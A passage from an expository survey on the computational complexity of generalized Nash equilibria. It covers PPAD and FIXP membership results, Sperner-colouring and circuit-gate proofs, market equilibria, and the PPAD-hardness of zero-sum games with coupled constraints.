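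The 2021 paper extends the result for concave games to Rosen's shared constraints, provided that at every allowed profile each player has some strategy that satisfies all inequality constraints strictly. The two tenants' game violates this condition, because one tenant has no slack when the other uses the whole line. Finding an exact equilibrium of their game is still in PPAD, because its constraints are linear with fixed coefficients and the 2024 result does not require slack.

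*The complexity of approximating a trembling hand perfect equilibrium* (2014) explains that FIXP cannot be compared directly with PPAD or NP because its solutions may be irrational. In the related class FIXP$_a$, the task is to find a rational point within a given distance of an exact solution. *On the Complexity of Exact Autobidding Equilibria* (2026) uses both classes to measure the difficulty of finding equilibria among automated bidders. Every problem in FIXP$_a$ can be solved with polynomial memory, though possibly in exponential time. Yannakakis thought it very doubtful that these problems can be solved in polynomial time, but knew of no proof that they cannot.

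For some problems, the complexity of both the exact and the approximate version is known. *FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) cites a model of first-price auctions in which finding an approximate equilibrium is PPAD-complete and finding an exact one is FIXP-complete. But an irrational equilibrium can still be easy to approximate, just as the digits of $1/\sqrt2$ are easy to compute. In a related auction model, where bidders stay within their budgets by sitting out some auctions at random, the only equilibrium may be irrational, yet a polynomial-time method approximates it.

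## Why finding an equilibrium is no harder than finding a fixed point

Finding a generalized Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard. For large classes of generalized games, the problem is also in PPAD because it reduces to End-of-a-Line, so it is no harder than finding an approximate Brouwer fixed point. The papers that prove this differ in the constraints they allow and in how they define a solution.

Debreu's proof suggests a reduction to finding a fixed point, because an equilibrium is a fixed point of the best-response correspondence $B$. But a computer must also be able to evaluate $B$ in polynomial time, and a search on a finite grid works only if $B$ changes little between neighbouring grid points. Suppose player 1 chooses $x_1$ in $[0,1]$ and has payoff $(x_2 - \tfrac12)x_1$. Her best response is 0 when $x_2 < 1/2$ and 1 when $x_2 > 1/2$, so it jumps around $x_2 = 1/2$ however fine the grid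 is.

### Approximate Kakutani fixed points

In 1994 Papadimitriou sketched a computational version of Kakutani's theorem in which the input lists the corners of each set $F(x)$. This format is of little use for games, since even a cube in 100 dimensions has about $10^{30}$ corners. Papadimitriou and colleagues instead describe $F(x)$ by a circuit that acts as a separation oracle. Given a tolerance $\alpha$, the task is to find points $x$ and $z$ in $[0,1]^d$ with $z \in F(x)$ and $x$ within $\alpha$ of $z$. If the oracle is weak, $z$ need only be close to $F(x)$.

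The assumptions here are stronger than Kakutani's. Each $F(x)$ must be convex and, if the oracle is weak, contain a ball of a stated radius $\eta$. $F$ must also be Lipschitz, meaning that the Hausdorff distance between $F(x)$ and $F(y)$ is at most $L$ times the distance between $x$ and $y$. The Hausdorff distance between two sets is the smallest $r$ such that every point of either set lies within $r$ of the other. If each $F(x)$ is closed, the Lipschitz condition implies that $F$ has a closed graph and is lower semicontinuous.

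The first step is to approximate $p(x)$, the point of $F(x)$ nearest to $x$, with the ellipsoid method. The method encloses $F(x)$ in an ellipsoid and queries the oracle at the centre. If the centre lies outside $F(x)$, the oracle's answer determines which half to discard. If the centre lies inside, the method discards the half further from $x$. It then encloses the remaining half in a smaller ellipsoid and repeats. The number of steps grows with the number of digits in $\eta$, not with $1/\eta$. If the ellipsoid's volume falls below that of a ball of radius $\eta$ before the oracle has accepted any centre, $F(x)$ was too small and the input violated the assumption.

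The second step is a colouring argument based on a lemma that Emanuel Sperner published in 1928. In two dimensions, divide the unit square into tiny triangles and colour each corner $x$ according to the displacement $g(x) = p(x) - x$:

- colour 0 if both coordinates of $g(x)$ are positive;
- colour 1 if the first coordinate is zero or negative;
- colour 2 if the first is positive and the second is zero or negative.

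The displacement never points out of the square, so with suitable rules for ties, colour 1 is absent from the left side, colour 2 from the bottom, and colour 0 from the right and the top. Sperner's lemma then guarantees a triangle with all three colours. Each coordinate of $g$ is positive at one corner of that triangle and zero or negative at another. If $g$ varies little across the triangle, both coordinates are close to zero, so $x$ is close to $F(x)$.

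The proof of the lemma also shows how to find the triangle. An edge is called a door if its ends have colours 0 and 1. A triangle with all three colours has one door, and every other triangle has two or none. We can enter the square through a door on the bottom side and keep walking through doors from triangle to triangle without having to choose between them. The bottom side has an odd number of doors and no other side has any, so at least one of these walks ends inside the square, at a triangle with all three colours.

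This is an End-of-a-Line problem whose nodes are triangles. For a tolerance of $10^{-100}$ there may be more than $10^{200}$ triangles, but finding the next one on a walk requires computing only a few colours, each in polynomial time.

### Making best responses change slowly

To apply this to games, Papadimitriou and colleagues subtract a small quadratic term from the payoffs. Suppose player 1 has payoff $(x_2 - \tfrac12)x_1 - \tfrac{\gamma}{2}x_1^2$ with $\gamma = 0.01$. Her best response is now $100(x_2 - \tfrac12)$, cut off at 0 and 1, so it rises continuously from 0 to 1 between $x_2 = 0.50$ and $x_2 = 0.51$ instead of jumping. The term changes her payoff by at most $\gamma/2 = 0.005$. At an equilibrium of the modified game, she can therefore gain at most 0.005 in the original game by deviating.

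In general, the new payoff is strongly concave: the best allowed strategy $y^*$ is better than any other allowed strategy $y$ by at least $\tfrac{\gamma}{2}|y - y^*|^2$. Berge's theorem says that a unique best response varies continuously but not how fast, so a quantitative version is needed. Suppose the payoff changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, and the feasible response set by at most $M$. If the others' strategies move by $\delta$, the best attainable payoff changes by at most $L(1+M)\delta$. The new best response lies within $M\delta$ of a strategy $w$ that was allowed before. At the old profile, $w$ falls short of the old best response $y^*$ by at most $2L(1+M)\delta$. Strong concavity then gives

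$$|w - y^*| \le 2\sqrt{\frac{L(1+M)\,\delta}{\gamma}}.$$

The square root is unavoidable when the feasible set moves. Suppose a player can choose any point in the unit square except those in the triangle with corners $(0,1)$, $(\sqrt t, 1)$ and $(0, 1-t)$, and wants to be as close as possible to $(0,2)$. Her best response is $(\sqrt t, 1)$. When $t$ rises from 0 to 0.0001, the feasible set changes by at most 0.0001, but her best response moves by 0.01. This barely affects the colouring argument, because squaring the grid spacing only doubles the number of digits needed.

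The resulting theorem puts the problem of finding an approximate equilibrium in PPAD for games with concave Lipschitz payoffs and one shared convex constraint, provided the set $C$ of allowed profiles contains a ball of a stated radius. A strong separation oracle for $C$ gives an $\varepsilon$-approximate equilibrium, and a weak one gives an $(\varepsilon,\eta)$-approximate equilibrium. Much of the proof bounds the errors that a weak oracle introduces.

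This theorem does not cover player-specific constraints. We cannot simply treat them as shared, because that can add equilibria, as it did in the game whose only equilibrium is $(2/3, 2/3)$.

### Exact equilibria from a circuit component

Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues avoid approximation by using the description of PPAD as the class of exact fixed-point problems for circuits that multiply only by constants. Their main tool is a component for such circuits, the linear-OPT-gate, which is guaranteed to solve a player's optimization problem only when the whole circuit is at a fixed point.

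The game with the equilibrium $(2/3, 2/3)$ shows how it works. Write $[t]$ for $t$ cut off at 0 and 1, and give each player an auxiliary number $\mu_i$ in $[0,1]$. For player 1, the circuit computes

$$x_1 \mapsto \left[x_1 + \tfrac12 - \mu_1\right], \qquad \mu_1 \mapsto \left[\mu_1 + x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 - 1\right],$$

and for player 2 it does the same with the indices exchanged. The term $\tfrac12$ pushes $x_1$ up, since player 1 prefers larger numbers, and $\mu_1$ pushes it back down when she exceeds her limit.

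At any fixed point, player 1 is exactly at her limit $1 - x_2/2$. If she were below it, $\mu_1$ would have to be 0, because otherwise it would fall. But then $x_1$ would rise unless it were already 1, and 1 is never below the limit. If she were above it, $\mu_1$ would have to be 1, and $x_1$ would fall unless it were already 0, which is never above the limit. The same holds for player 2, and the only fixed point is $x_1 = x_2 = 2/3$ with $\mu_1 = \mu_2 = 1/2$.

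For general linear constraints $A_i x_i \le b_i(x_{-i})$, the component multiplies the slope of player $i$'s payoff by a small constant $\kappa$, which is $1/2$ in the example. At a fixed point where no strategy is at the edge of its range,

$$\kappa\, \nabla_i u_i(x) = A_i^{\mathsf T}\mu_i.$$

This is the first-order condition with shadow prices $\mu_i/\kappa$. Since no entry of $\mu_i$ can exceed 1, $\kappa$ must be small enough that the shadow prices can get large enough to enforce the constraints. With $\kappa = 2$, the only fixed point in the example would be $(1,1)$, which violates both constraints. The hardest part of the proof is showing that one can compute a small enough $\kappa$ in advance, without knowing the other players' strategies.

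Here the proof uses the assumption that $A_i$ is fixed. If the coefficients depended on the other players, the circuit would have to multiply them by $\mu_i$, which it cannot do. No other construction could avoid this restriction entirely. A component that allowed a variable coefficient $a$ could find the smallest $x$ with $ax \ge 1$, which is $1/a$. A circuit could then send $y$ to $2/y$ on $[1,2]$, and its only fixed point would be $\sqrt2$. But circuits of this kind always have a rational fixed point.

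The theorem on exact rational equilibria assumes that every player always has an allowed response, but this fails for the three tenants who share an internet line. If the shared constraints are linear, however, we can apply a single component to the maximization in Rosen's proof. That maximization is always over the same nonempty set $C$, so the component finds an exact variational equilibrium.

### Were these the first results?

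Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues write that, to the best of their knowledge, theirs are "the first PPAD-membership results for generalized equilibria". This is too strong as stated, because Papadimitriou and colleagues had published their theorem a year earlier, and it covers games with a shared constraint, under which a player's options depend on what the others do. The 2024 paper cites that theorem, but as a result about approximate equilibria of concave games. Unlike the earlier result, the later one finds exact equilibria and allows player-specific constraints.

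Even that combination had a precedent, which the 2024 paper discusses. In 2013 Shiva Kintali and colleagues proved that finding an exact personalized equilibrium is in PPAD. In such an equilibrium, each player decides which of her actions to pair with which of her opponents' actions, but she cannot use an opponent's action more often than the opponent plays it. Suppose player 2 plays heads with probability 0.3 and tails with probability 0.7, and player 1 wants to match. If they randomized independently, player 1 could match with probability at most 0.7. By pairing heads with heads with weight 0.3 and tails with tails with weight 0.7, she can always match.

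Player 1's constraint caps the total weight of the pairs containing player 2's heads at 0.3. Player 2's strategy therefore appears on the right-hand side of a linear inequality that binds only player 1, which is the form the component handles. Kintali and colleagues first found approximate equilibria, then rounded them to exact ones with a long argument specific to this problem. The 2024 contribution was a general theorem whose proof replaces that argument with a few lines.

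### Market equilibria

Consumers' budgets are player-specific constraints, so the theorem about shared constraints does not cover markets. Papadimitriou and colleagues prove separately that finding an approximate Walrasian (competitive) equilibrium is in PPAD for economies without production. They assume that each consumer owns a positive amount of every good and has a concave, Lipschitz utility function given by a circuit. A solution is a set of prices and affordable bundles for which every consumer is within $\varepsilon$ of her best attainable utility and the demand for each good differs from its supply by at most a fraction $\varepsilon$. Membership in PPAD was previously known only for piecewise-linear utilities. Others had already proved PPAD-hardness for particular kinds of concave utility.

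The proof uses one fictitious player for prices and another for total excess demand, and it needs a bound on how fast the allowed choices change with prices. Arrow and Debreu used an assumption about endowments to keep budget sets from jumping, and here the same assumption limits how quickly those sets move. Suppose a consumer owns $(0.9, 0.1)$ and can choose at most two units of each good. If the price of good 1 rises by $\delta$ and that of good 2 falls by $\delta$, the cost of a bundle she could afford exceeds her new income by at most $2.8\delta$. Her income is at least 0.1 at any prices, so scaling the bundle down by a fraction of at most $28\delta$ makes it affordable again and moves it by less than $80\delta$. If she owned only good 1, her income could fall to zero and no such bound would hold.

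Economists and computer scientists had long studied exact solutions for special utilities. In 1976 Curtis Eaves used Lemke's path-following method to treat linear utilities in economies without production, a case that has had a polynomial-time method since 2007. In 2011 Vijay Vazirani and Yannakakis proved that finding exact equilibria is in PPAD for separable piecewise-linear utilities. With these, a consumer's utility is a sum over goods, and each term is a concave curve made of straight pieces. They considered using circuits that do not multiply variables, but did not see how to do it. Later papers extended path-following to more general utilities and to production, and each needed its own proof that the path does not go to infinity.

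The component developed by Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues makes the circuit approach work and recovers these membership results. It also handles separable utilities with exponentially many pieces, as long as a small Boolean circuit describes them. Path-following methods cannot show membership in this case because they need a separate variable for each piece.

### The quasi-variational inequality

Player-specific constraints with variable coefficients require a different approach, which starts from the players' first-order conditions. Suppose each payoff is differentiable and concave in the player's own strategy and each feasible response set is convex. Let

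$$F(x) = \big(-\nabla_1 u_1(x), \dots, -\nabla_n u_n(x)\big), \qquad Q(x) = A_1(x_{-1}) \times \dots \times A_n(x_{-n}).$$

The quasi-variational inequality asks for a profile $x^* \in Q(x^*)$ such that

$$F(x^*) \cdot (y - x^*) \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } y \in Q(x^*).$$

Its solutions are exactly the generalized Nash equilibria. At an equilibrium, $x_i^*$ maximizes a concave function over the convex set $A_i(x_{-i}^*)$, so $\nabla_i u_i(x^*) \cdot (y_i - x_i^*) \le 0$ for every allowed $y_i$. Adding these inequalities over all players and changing the sign gives the condition above. The converse follows as it did for the variational inequality, by changing one player's strategy at a time. If the right-hand side is $-\varepsilon$ instead of 0, the same argument shows that no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$.

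We can also write the problem as a fixed-point problem. Starting from a profile $x$, each player steps in the direction in which her payoff rises fastest, and we then project the result onto $Q(x)$. The profile $x$ is a fixed point of this map exactly when it solves the inequality.

*Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* proves that finding an approximate solution is in PPAD when $F$ is Lipschitz and

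$$Q_\nu(x) = \{y \in [0,1]^d : A(x)\,y \le b(x) + \nu\},$$

where circuits compute Lipschitz functions $A$ and $b$, and $\nu > 0$ relaxes every inequality slightly. The unrelaxed set must never be empty. As an application, the paper extends the membership result for generalized equilibria to constraints $A_i(x_{-i})x_i \le b_i(x_{-i}) + \nu$, in which rivals may affect the coefficients as well as the right-hand side. This covers the constraint $x_1x_2 \le 1/2$, whose game had the irrational equilibrium $1/\sqrt2$. The solution is then an approximate equilibrium of a slightly relaxed game.

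### Why the constraints must be relaxed

Without the relaxation there may be no solution at all, because a polytope can change abruptly even when its coefficients vary continuously. The earlier game in which player 1 suddenly loses her options has this form. Her constraint there is equivalent to

$$\max\{0,\, x_2 - \tfrac12\}\cdot x_1 \le 0,$$

which allows all of $[0,1]$ when $x_2 \le 1/2$ and only 0 when $x_2 > 1/2$. She prefers larger numbers, player 2 wants to match her, and no equilibrium exists.

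If the right-hand side is $\nu = 0.01$, player 1's upper limit is 1 for $x_2 \le 0.51$ and $0.01/(x_2 - \tfrac12)$ for larger $x_2$. The limit is now continuous in $x_2$, and both players choose about 0.519 in equilibrium. As $\nu$ goes to 0, this equilibrium converges to $(1/2, 1/2)$, from which player 1 would deviate in the original game. A computed solution can therefore satisfy every constraint to a hundred decimal places even though the original game has no equilibrium.

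The relaxation also makes the problem tractable for a grid search. Any point $w$ in the unrelaxed set $Q(x)$ satisfies the relaxed constraints with a margin of $\nu$. Suppose $x$ moves by $\delta$, and each side of each inequality changes by at most $L\delta$. A point $y$ of $Q_\nu(x)$ may violate the new constraints by up to $2L\delta$. Mixing it with $w$, with a weight of $2L\delta/\nu$ on $w$, makes it feasible again. The points of $[0,1]^d$ are at most $\sqrt d$ apart, so the sets move by at most $2L\sqrt d\,\delta/\nu$. For $\nu = 10^{-100}$ this rate is enormous, but writing it down takes only about a hundred digits. If the unrelaxed sets always have positive volume, the relaxation is unnecessary.

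Even so, the square with the missing corner shows that the projection onto a moving set may change as fast as the square root of $\delta$. The proof in *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* therefore uses Sperner colourings directly instead of a Lipschitz Brouwer function.

Papadimitriou and colleagues need a tolerance $\eta$ for weak oracles, but this tolerance admits $(0,0)$ as a solution for the two tenants. Relaxing the constraints by $\nu$ avoids this weakness, because each tenant's deviation to 1 then counts and so $(0,0)$ is not a solution.

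*The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory*, written independently at about the same time, allows feasible sets that are not polytopes. For example, player 1 might choose a point in a disc of radius $1 - x_2/2$. Separation oracles describe the sets, which must be convex and change at a bounded rate as the other players' strategies change. The game with the sudden loss of options violates the bounded-rate assumption unless one relaxes its constraint first.

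The paper also proves membership in PPAD for generalized quasi-variational inequalities, in which $F$ may be a correspondence. These can describe payoffs with kinks, such as $-|x_1 - x_2|$, whose slope at $x_1 = x_2$ can be any number from $-1$ to $1$. Using a modified inequality, the paper proves PPAD-completeness for equilibria that also withstand deviations by coalitions of bounded size, if payoffs are concave in the strategies of several players together. *The Complexity of Correlated Equilibria in Generalized Games* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2025) proves membership for correlated equilibria under coupled constraints.

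### Which of Debreu's games are covered

All the results in the table require concave payoffs.

| Result | Constraints | Further conditions | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papadimitriou and colleagues, games | One shared convex set, given by a separation oracle | Lipschitz payoffs; the set contains a ball | Approximate; with a weak oracle, also a tolerance $\eta$ for the constraint |
| Papadimitriou and colleagues, markets | Budgets | Lipschitz utilities; everyone owns some of every good | Approximate prices and bundles |
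| Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues | $A_i x_i \le b_i(x_{-i})$ with $A_i$ fixed | Circuits for the slopes and for $b_i$ do not multiply variables | Exact and rational |
| *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* | $A_i(x_{-i})x_i \le b_i(x_{-i}) + \nu$ | Lipschitz payoffs, slopes and coefficients | Approximate, for constraints relaxed by $\nu > 0$ |
| *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* | Convex sets that move at a bounded rate, given by separation oracles | Circuits for the functions | Approximate |

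The problem of finding exact equilibria, which may be irrational, belongs to FIXP instead. Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues say that extending their earlier FIXP result to generalized equilibria is "almost immediate", but they do not carry it out.

Debreu's 1952 theorem also covers games without convexity, such as the game in which a player's best responses form a cross and the game in which a plant owner cannot operate at medium levels. None of the results in the table applies to these games if the input describes only payoffs and constraints. But Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues prove membership in PPAD for any game in which a circuit without multiplication of variables computes one best response for each player. In the game with the cross, player 1 can copy player 2's point, and the plant owner's best response is $1 - x_2/8$. Finding an equilibrium of either game is therefore in PPAD once somebody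 has solved the players' optimization problems by hand.

Payoffs that are quasiconcave but not concave leave a more serious gap, because even the convex version of Debreu's theorem allows them. For such payoffs, a point can satisfy the first-order conditions without being a best response. For example, the payoff $x_1^2$ on $[0,1]$ has slope zero at 0, so 0 satisfies the variational inequality, but the best choice is 1.

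There is also a reason not to expect a membership theorem for all quasiconcave payoffs given by circuits. Take a Boolean formula in $m$ variables with at most one satisfying assignment $c$, and let a single player choose a point in $[0,1]^m$. Her payoff is

$$u(x) = \max\Big\{0,\ 1 - 4\max_j |x_j - c_j|\Big\}$$

if $c$ exists, and 0 everywhere otherwise. A small circuit can compute this without knowing $c$, by rounding $x$ to zeros and ones and testing the formula there. The payoff is continuous and quasiconcave, since it has a single peak and the points above any given level form a box.

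If $c$ exists, rounding the coordinates of any $1/2$-approximate equilibrium gives $c$. In 1986 Leslie Valiant and Vijay Vazirani gave a randomized reduction from satisfiability to formulas with at most one satisfying assignment. So if the search for these equilibria were in PPAD, an argument like Megiddo's would give short, checkable proofs of unsatisfiability with the help of random choices. Complexity theorists consider this very unlikely.

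## How a coupled constraint makes zero-sum games hard

Generalized games are at least as hard to solve as ordinary games, including the two-player games that Chen and colleagues proved PPAD-hard. Best responses in those two-player games often jump, but Papadimitriou and colleagues prove PPAD-hardness even without such jumps, for games with strongly concave polynomial payoffs of bounded degree in which each coordinate of a strategy ranges over a fixed interval.

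Their proof starts from Brouwer fixed points. They show that it is PPAD-hard to find a fixed point of a function $F$, even to within a constant error, when $F$ is a polynomial of constant degree. They then turn $F$ into a game. A two-player game illustrates the idea. Let $F$ map $[0,1]^d$ to itself, let player 1 choose $x$ and player 2 choose $y$ in $[0,1]^d$, and let their payoffs be

$$-|x - F(y)|^2 \quad \text{and} \quad -|y - x|^2.$$

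Player 1's best response is to play $F(y)$, and player 2's is to copy $x$, so in equilibrium $x = y = F(y)$. If neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, then $x$ lies within $\sqrt\varepsilon$ of both $y$ and $F(y)$, so $y$ is within $2\sqrt\varepsilon$ of $F(y)$.

Player 2 copies player 1 here because her payoff rewards it. This doesn't work in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. Player 1 would lose whatever player 2 gained by staying close, so player 1 would move away. Linear programming solves finite two-player zero-sum games in polynomial time. But a coupled constraint can force player 2 to copy player 1 even without a reward.

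### Copying by constraint

Let $B$ be any $n \times n$ table of payoffs. Player 1 chooses a probability distribution $x$ over $n$ actions, and player 2 chooses a distribution $y$ over the same actions. Player 1 receives $x^{\mathsf T}By$, and player 2 loses the same amount. Player 1 may choose any distribution, but player 2 must choose $y = x$, so $A_2(x) = \{x\}$.

In equilibrium $y = x$, and player 2 has no other allowed strategy. Player 1 considers deviations while $y$ stays fixed at $x$. So the profile $(x,x)$ is a generalized Nash equilibrium exactly when

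$$x^{\mathsf T}Bx \ge (x')^{\mathsf T}Bx \quad \text{for every distribution } x'.$$

This is the definition of a symmetric Nash equilibrium of the symmetric game with table $B$, in which each of two players receives $B_{ij}$ for playing action $i$ against action $j$. That game need not be zero-sum. The copying constraint satisfies the conditions of the convex version of Debreu's theorem, so an equilibrium always exists. This gives another proof of Nash's result that every symmetric game has a symmetric equilibrium.

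Symmetric equilibria are as hard to find as any others. Take an arbitrary two-player game with positive payoffs, where $R$ holds the row player's payoffs and $C$ the column player's, and let

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & R \\ C^{\mathsf T} & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

A strategy in the symmetric game splits into a part $p$ on the rows and a part $q$ on the columns. The payoffs are $Rq$ for the rows and $C^{\mathsf T}p$ for the columns. In a symmetric equilibrium neither part can be zero. If $q$ were zero, for example, every row would have payoff zero and every column a positive payoff. So $p$ puts weight only on the best rows against $q$, and $q$ only on the best columns against $p$. Scaling each part up to total probability 1 gives a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

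*The Complexity of Symmetric Equilibria in Min-Max Optimization and Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of reduction with the theorem of Chen and colleagues to show that finding a symmetric equilibrium is PPAD-hard, even if an error of $n^{-c}$ is allowed, for any constant $c > 0$. The same is therefore true of finding an equilibrium in zero-sum games with a copying constraint. Finding even an exact equilibrium of these games is in PPAD, because player 2's constraints are linear inequalities in which $x$ affects only the right-hand side.

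The game of hawk and dove is a small example. Two animals meet over food, and each either fights (hawk) or gives way (dove). A hawk gets $-1$ against a hawk and 2 against a dove, while a dove gets 0 against a hawk and 1 against a dove:

$$B = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Suppose players 1 and 2 play hawk with probabilities $p$ and $q$. Player 1 then earns $2 - 3q$ from hawk and $1 - q$ from dove, so hawk is better when $q < 1/2$ and dove when $q > 1/2$. The constraint gives $q = p$, so player 1 would switch to hawk if $p$ were below $1/2$ and to dove if it were above $1/2$. In the only equilibrium, both players play hawk with probability $1/2$, and player 2 loses $1/2$.

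Without the constraint, player 2 would always play hawk, because that makes player 1's payoff smaller whatever player 1 does. Player 1 would reply with dove, and both payoffs would be 0. With the constraint, if player 1 expected player 2 to match her strategy, she would maximize $x^{\mathsf T}Bx = 1 - 2p^2$ and always play dove, for a payoff of 1. The definition of equilibrium excludes this reasoning because it holds the other player's strategy fixed.

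Neither half of the problem is hard on its own. Every profile with $x = y$ is allowed, so finding an allowed profile is trivial, and without the constraint the game is a linear program. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* puts this in terms of the quasi-variational inequality. With fixed feasible sets, such an inequality is easy if the function $F$ in it is monotone, meaning that

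$$(F(z) - F(z')) \cdot (z - z') \ge 0 \quad \text{for all } z \text{ and } z'.$$

The payoff $x^{\mathsf T}By$ gives $F(x,y) = (-By,\ B^{\mathsf T}x)$, so the product above is always zero. The inequality is hard to solve only because the set of allowed deviations depends on the solution.

The paper's own version of the copying construction uses strategies in $[0,1]^d$ instead of probability distributions. With the payoff still linear in each player's strategy and the constraints still linear, it proves the stronger result that the problem is PPAD-hard even when the permitted error is a constant that does not shrink as $d$ grows. The problem also stays hard if the constraint is relaxed slightly. Suppose all entries of $B$ lie between $-1$ and $1$, and $y$ may differ from $x$ by up to $\nu$ in each coordinate. This changes player 1's payoff from any strategy by at most $n\nu$, so an $\varepsilon$-approximate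 equilibrium still gives a symmetric equilibrium with error at most $\varepsilon + 2n\nu$.

### When the constraint binds both players

Now suppose that $x = y$ is a shared constraint. Player 1 can no longer deviate on her own either, so every profile with $x = y$ is an equilibrium, including the one in which both always play hawk. Finding an equilibrium is now easy, because an algorithm can output any of these profiles.

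A shared constraint can leave players some freedom to change their strategies if it only keeps those strategies close, for example by requiring $|x_i - y_i| \le \Delta$ in every coordinate. Even then, one can compute a variational equilibrium in polynomial time for the payoff $x^{\mathsf T}By$, because the allowed profiles form a fixed convex set and the function $F$ is monotone. The same holds whenever player 1's payoff is concave in $x$ and convex in $y$. A shared convex constraint can therefore make a zero-sum game hard only if some player's payoff is not concave in her own strategy.

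The existence theorems do not cover such payoffs, and an equilibrium may not exist even without coupled constraints. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, give the example of $(x-y)^2$ with $x$ and $y$ in $[0,1]$, which the first player tries to minimize and the second tries to maximize. This is the earlier game where one player follows and the other moves away, which has no equilibrium. They prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game of this type has an equilibrium, even an approximate one with a constant error.

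A weaker solution is the $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-local equilibrium, in which neither player can gain $\varepsilon$ or more by an allowed move of length at most $\delta$. Let $G$ be a bound on the slope of the payoff and $L$ a bound on how fast the slope changes. If $\delta < \varepsilon/G$, a move that short can never gain $\varepsilon$, so every allowed profile is a solution. If $\delta$ is as large as the strategy sets, this is the original problem, which may have no solution.

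A local equilibrium always exists if $\delta < \sqrt{2\varepsilon/L}$. The proof uses a map that moves each player's strategy a step in the direction that raises her own payoff fastest, then projects the resulting profile onto the set of allowed profiles. By Brouwer's theorem this map has a fixed point. The fixed point is stationary, meaning that no small allowed move by either player raises her payoff to first order. A move of length $\delta$ from there therefore gains at most $L\delta^2/2$, which is less than $\varepsilon$. In the example with $(x-y)^2$, the profile $(1/2,1/2)$ is stationary, and a move of length $\delta$ gains the second player only $\delta^2$.

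Stationary points are also easier to recognise than local equilibria. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* points out that checking whether an arbitrary profile is a local equilibrium can be hard, but one can check stationarity in polynomial time. When each player's payoff is concave in their own strategy, the stationary points are exactly the generalized Nash equilibria.

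### The first hardness theorem

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that finding a local equilibrium in this intermediate range is PPAD-complete. Their theorem concerns smooth payoffs that need not be concave for either player, and players who share one set of linear constraints. The problem remains hard when $1/\varepsilon$, $1/\delta$, $G$ and $L$ are all at most polynomial in the number of variables $d$. So unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm can solve this one in time polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$.

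Minimizing a single function is much easier. If its values lie between $-M$ and $M$, gradient descent finds an approximate local minimum in about $ML/\varepsilon$ steps, even if the function is not convex. Each useful step lowers the value, so the value measures progress, and it cannot fall below $-M$. In a zero-sum game, one player's improvements lower the value and the other's raise it, so a path of improving moves can return to the same values and may even form a cycle.

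Daskalakis and colleagues also proved a bound that does not depend on any assumption about complexity classes. A method that can only evaluate the payoff and its slopes at chosen points may need a number of evaluations exponential in $d$, even when the other parameters are polynomial in $d$.

Their proof encodes a variant of Sperner's colouring problem that uses $2d$ colours instead of $d+1$ and assigns $d$ colours to every corner. Building a smooth payoff from these colours requires interpolating between the corners, which disturbs the slopes by an amount that depends on $x - y$. The shared constraint keeps this disturbance small by keeping $x$ close to $y$. Later proofs don't use colouring, which makes the constraint's role easier to see.

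### Two players with the same direction

Let $F$ assign a direction to each point of $[0,1]^d$, and let player 1 receive, and player 2 pay,

$$f(x,y) = F(x) \cdot (x - y), \qquad \text{with } |x_i - y_i| \le \Delta \text{ for every } i.$$

The slope of each player's payoff in her own strategy is

$$\text{player 1: } F(x) + J(x)^{\mathsf T}(x-y), \qquad \text{player 2: } F(x),$$

where $J(x)$ is the matrix of partial derivatives of $F$. Although the players have opposite interests, both want to move in the direction $F(x)$, apart from the extra term in player 1's slope. The constraint makes that term small.

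A stationary point should therefore give a point $z$ from which nobody can move in the direction $F(z)$ without leaving $[0,1]^d$. Such a point solves the variational inequality $F(z) \cdot (z' - z) \le 0$ for all $z'$ in $[0,1]^d$. The shared constraint may block one player who wants to move, but it can never block both. Suppose $F_i$ is positive, so both players want to raise their $i$-th coordinate. The player whose coordinate is smaller can do so, since this brings her closer to the other. If the coordinates are equal, both can move. So at a stationary point, either $x_i$ and $y_i$ are already close to the upper end of the interval, or $F_i(x)$ is close to zero. The argument works for each coordinate separately because both the box and the shared constraint restrict each coordinate separately.

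An example with one variable per player shows what would go wrong without the constraint. Let $F(z) = z + 0.2$, which is always positive, so the only solution of the variational inequality is $z = 1$. At the profile $(0.4,\ 1)$, player 2 is at the upper end of its range and player 1's slope is $0.6 + (0.4 - 1) = 0$. This profile is therefore stationary, although $0.4$ is far from the solution. If the players must stay within $\Delta = 0.1$ of each other, the difference term in each slope is at most $0.1$ in size, while $F$ is at least $0.2$. Both slopes are then always positive, so the only stationary point is $(1,1)$.

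The variational inequality is PPAD-hard even when $F$ is linear, $F(z) = Dz + c$. *Improved Hardness Results for Min-Max Optimization with Coupled Constraints* derives this from polymatrix games, in which each player's payoff is the sum of her payoffs from separate two-player games with the others. When every player has two actions, $z_i$ is the probability that player $i$ plays the first, and $F_i(z)$ is how much more she earns from the first than from the second. $F_i$ is linear in the other players' probabilities, and the solutions of the variational inequality are the Nash equilibria.

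With a linear $F$, the payoff $f$ is quadratic in $x$ and linear in $y$. The paper therefore proves PPAD-hardness under a shared linear constraint even when only one player has a non-concave payoff and the error is constant. The theorem also narrows the gap between trivial and hard values of $\delta$. Every profile is a solution when $\delta$ is below $\varepsilon/G$. The earlier proof established hardness only when $\delta$ was about $d^{30}$ times that value, while the new proof needs a factor of only about $\sqrt d$.

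The problem is easy when player 1's payoff $f$ is concave in $x$. The second derivatives of $f$ in $x$ form the matrix $D + D^{\mathsf T}$, so $f$ is concave when this matrix has no positive eigenvalue. In that case $-F$ is monotone, which makes the variational inequality easy to solve. Player 1's payoff is therefore not concave in the hard instances, whereas under the player-specific copying constraint linear payoffs are enough for hardness.

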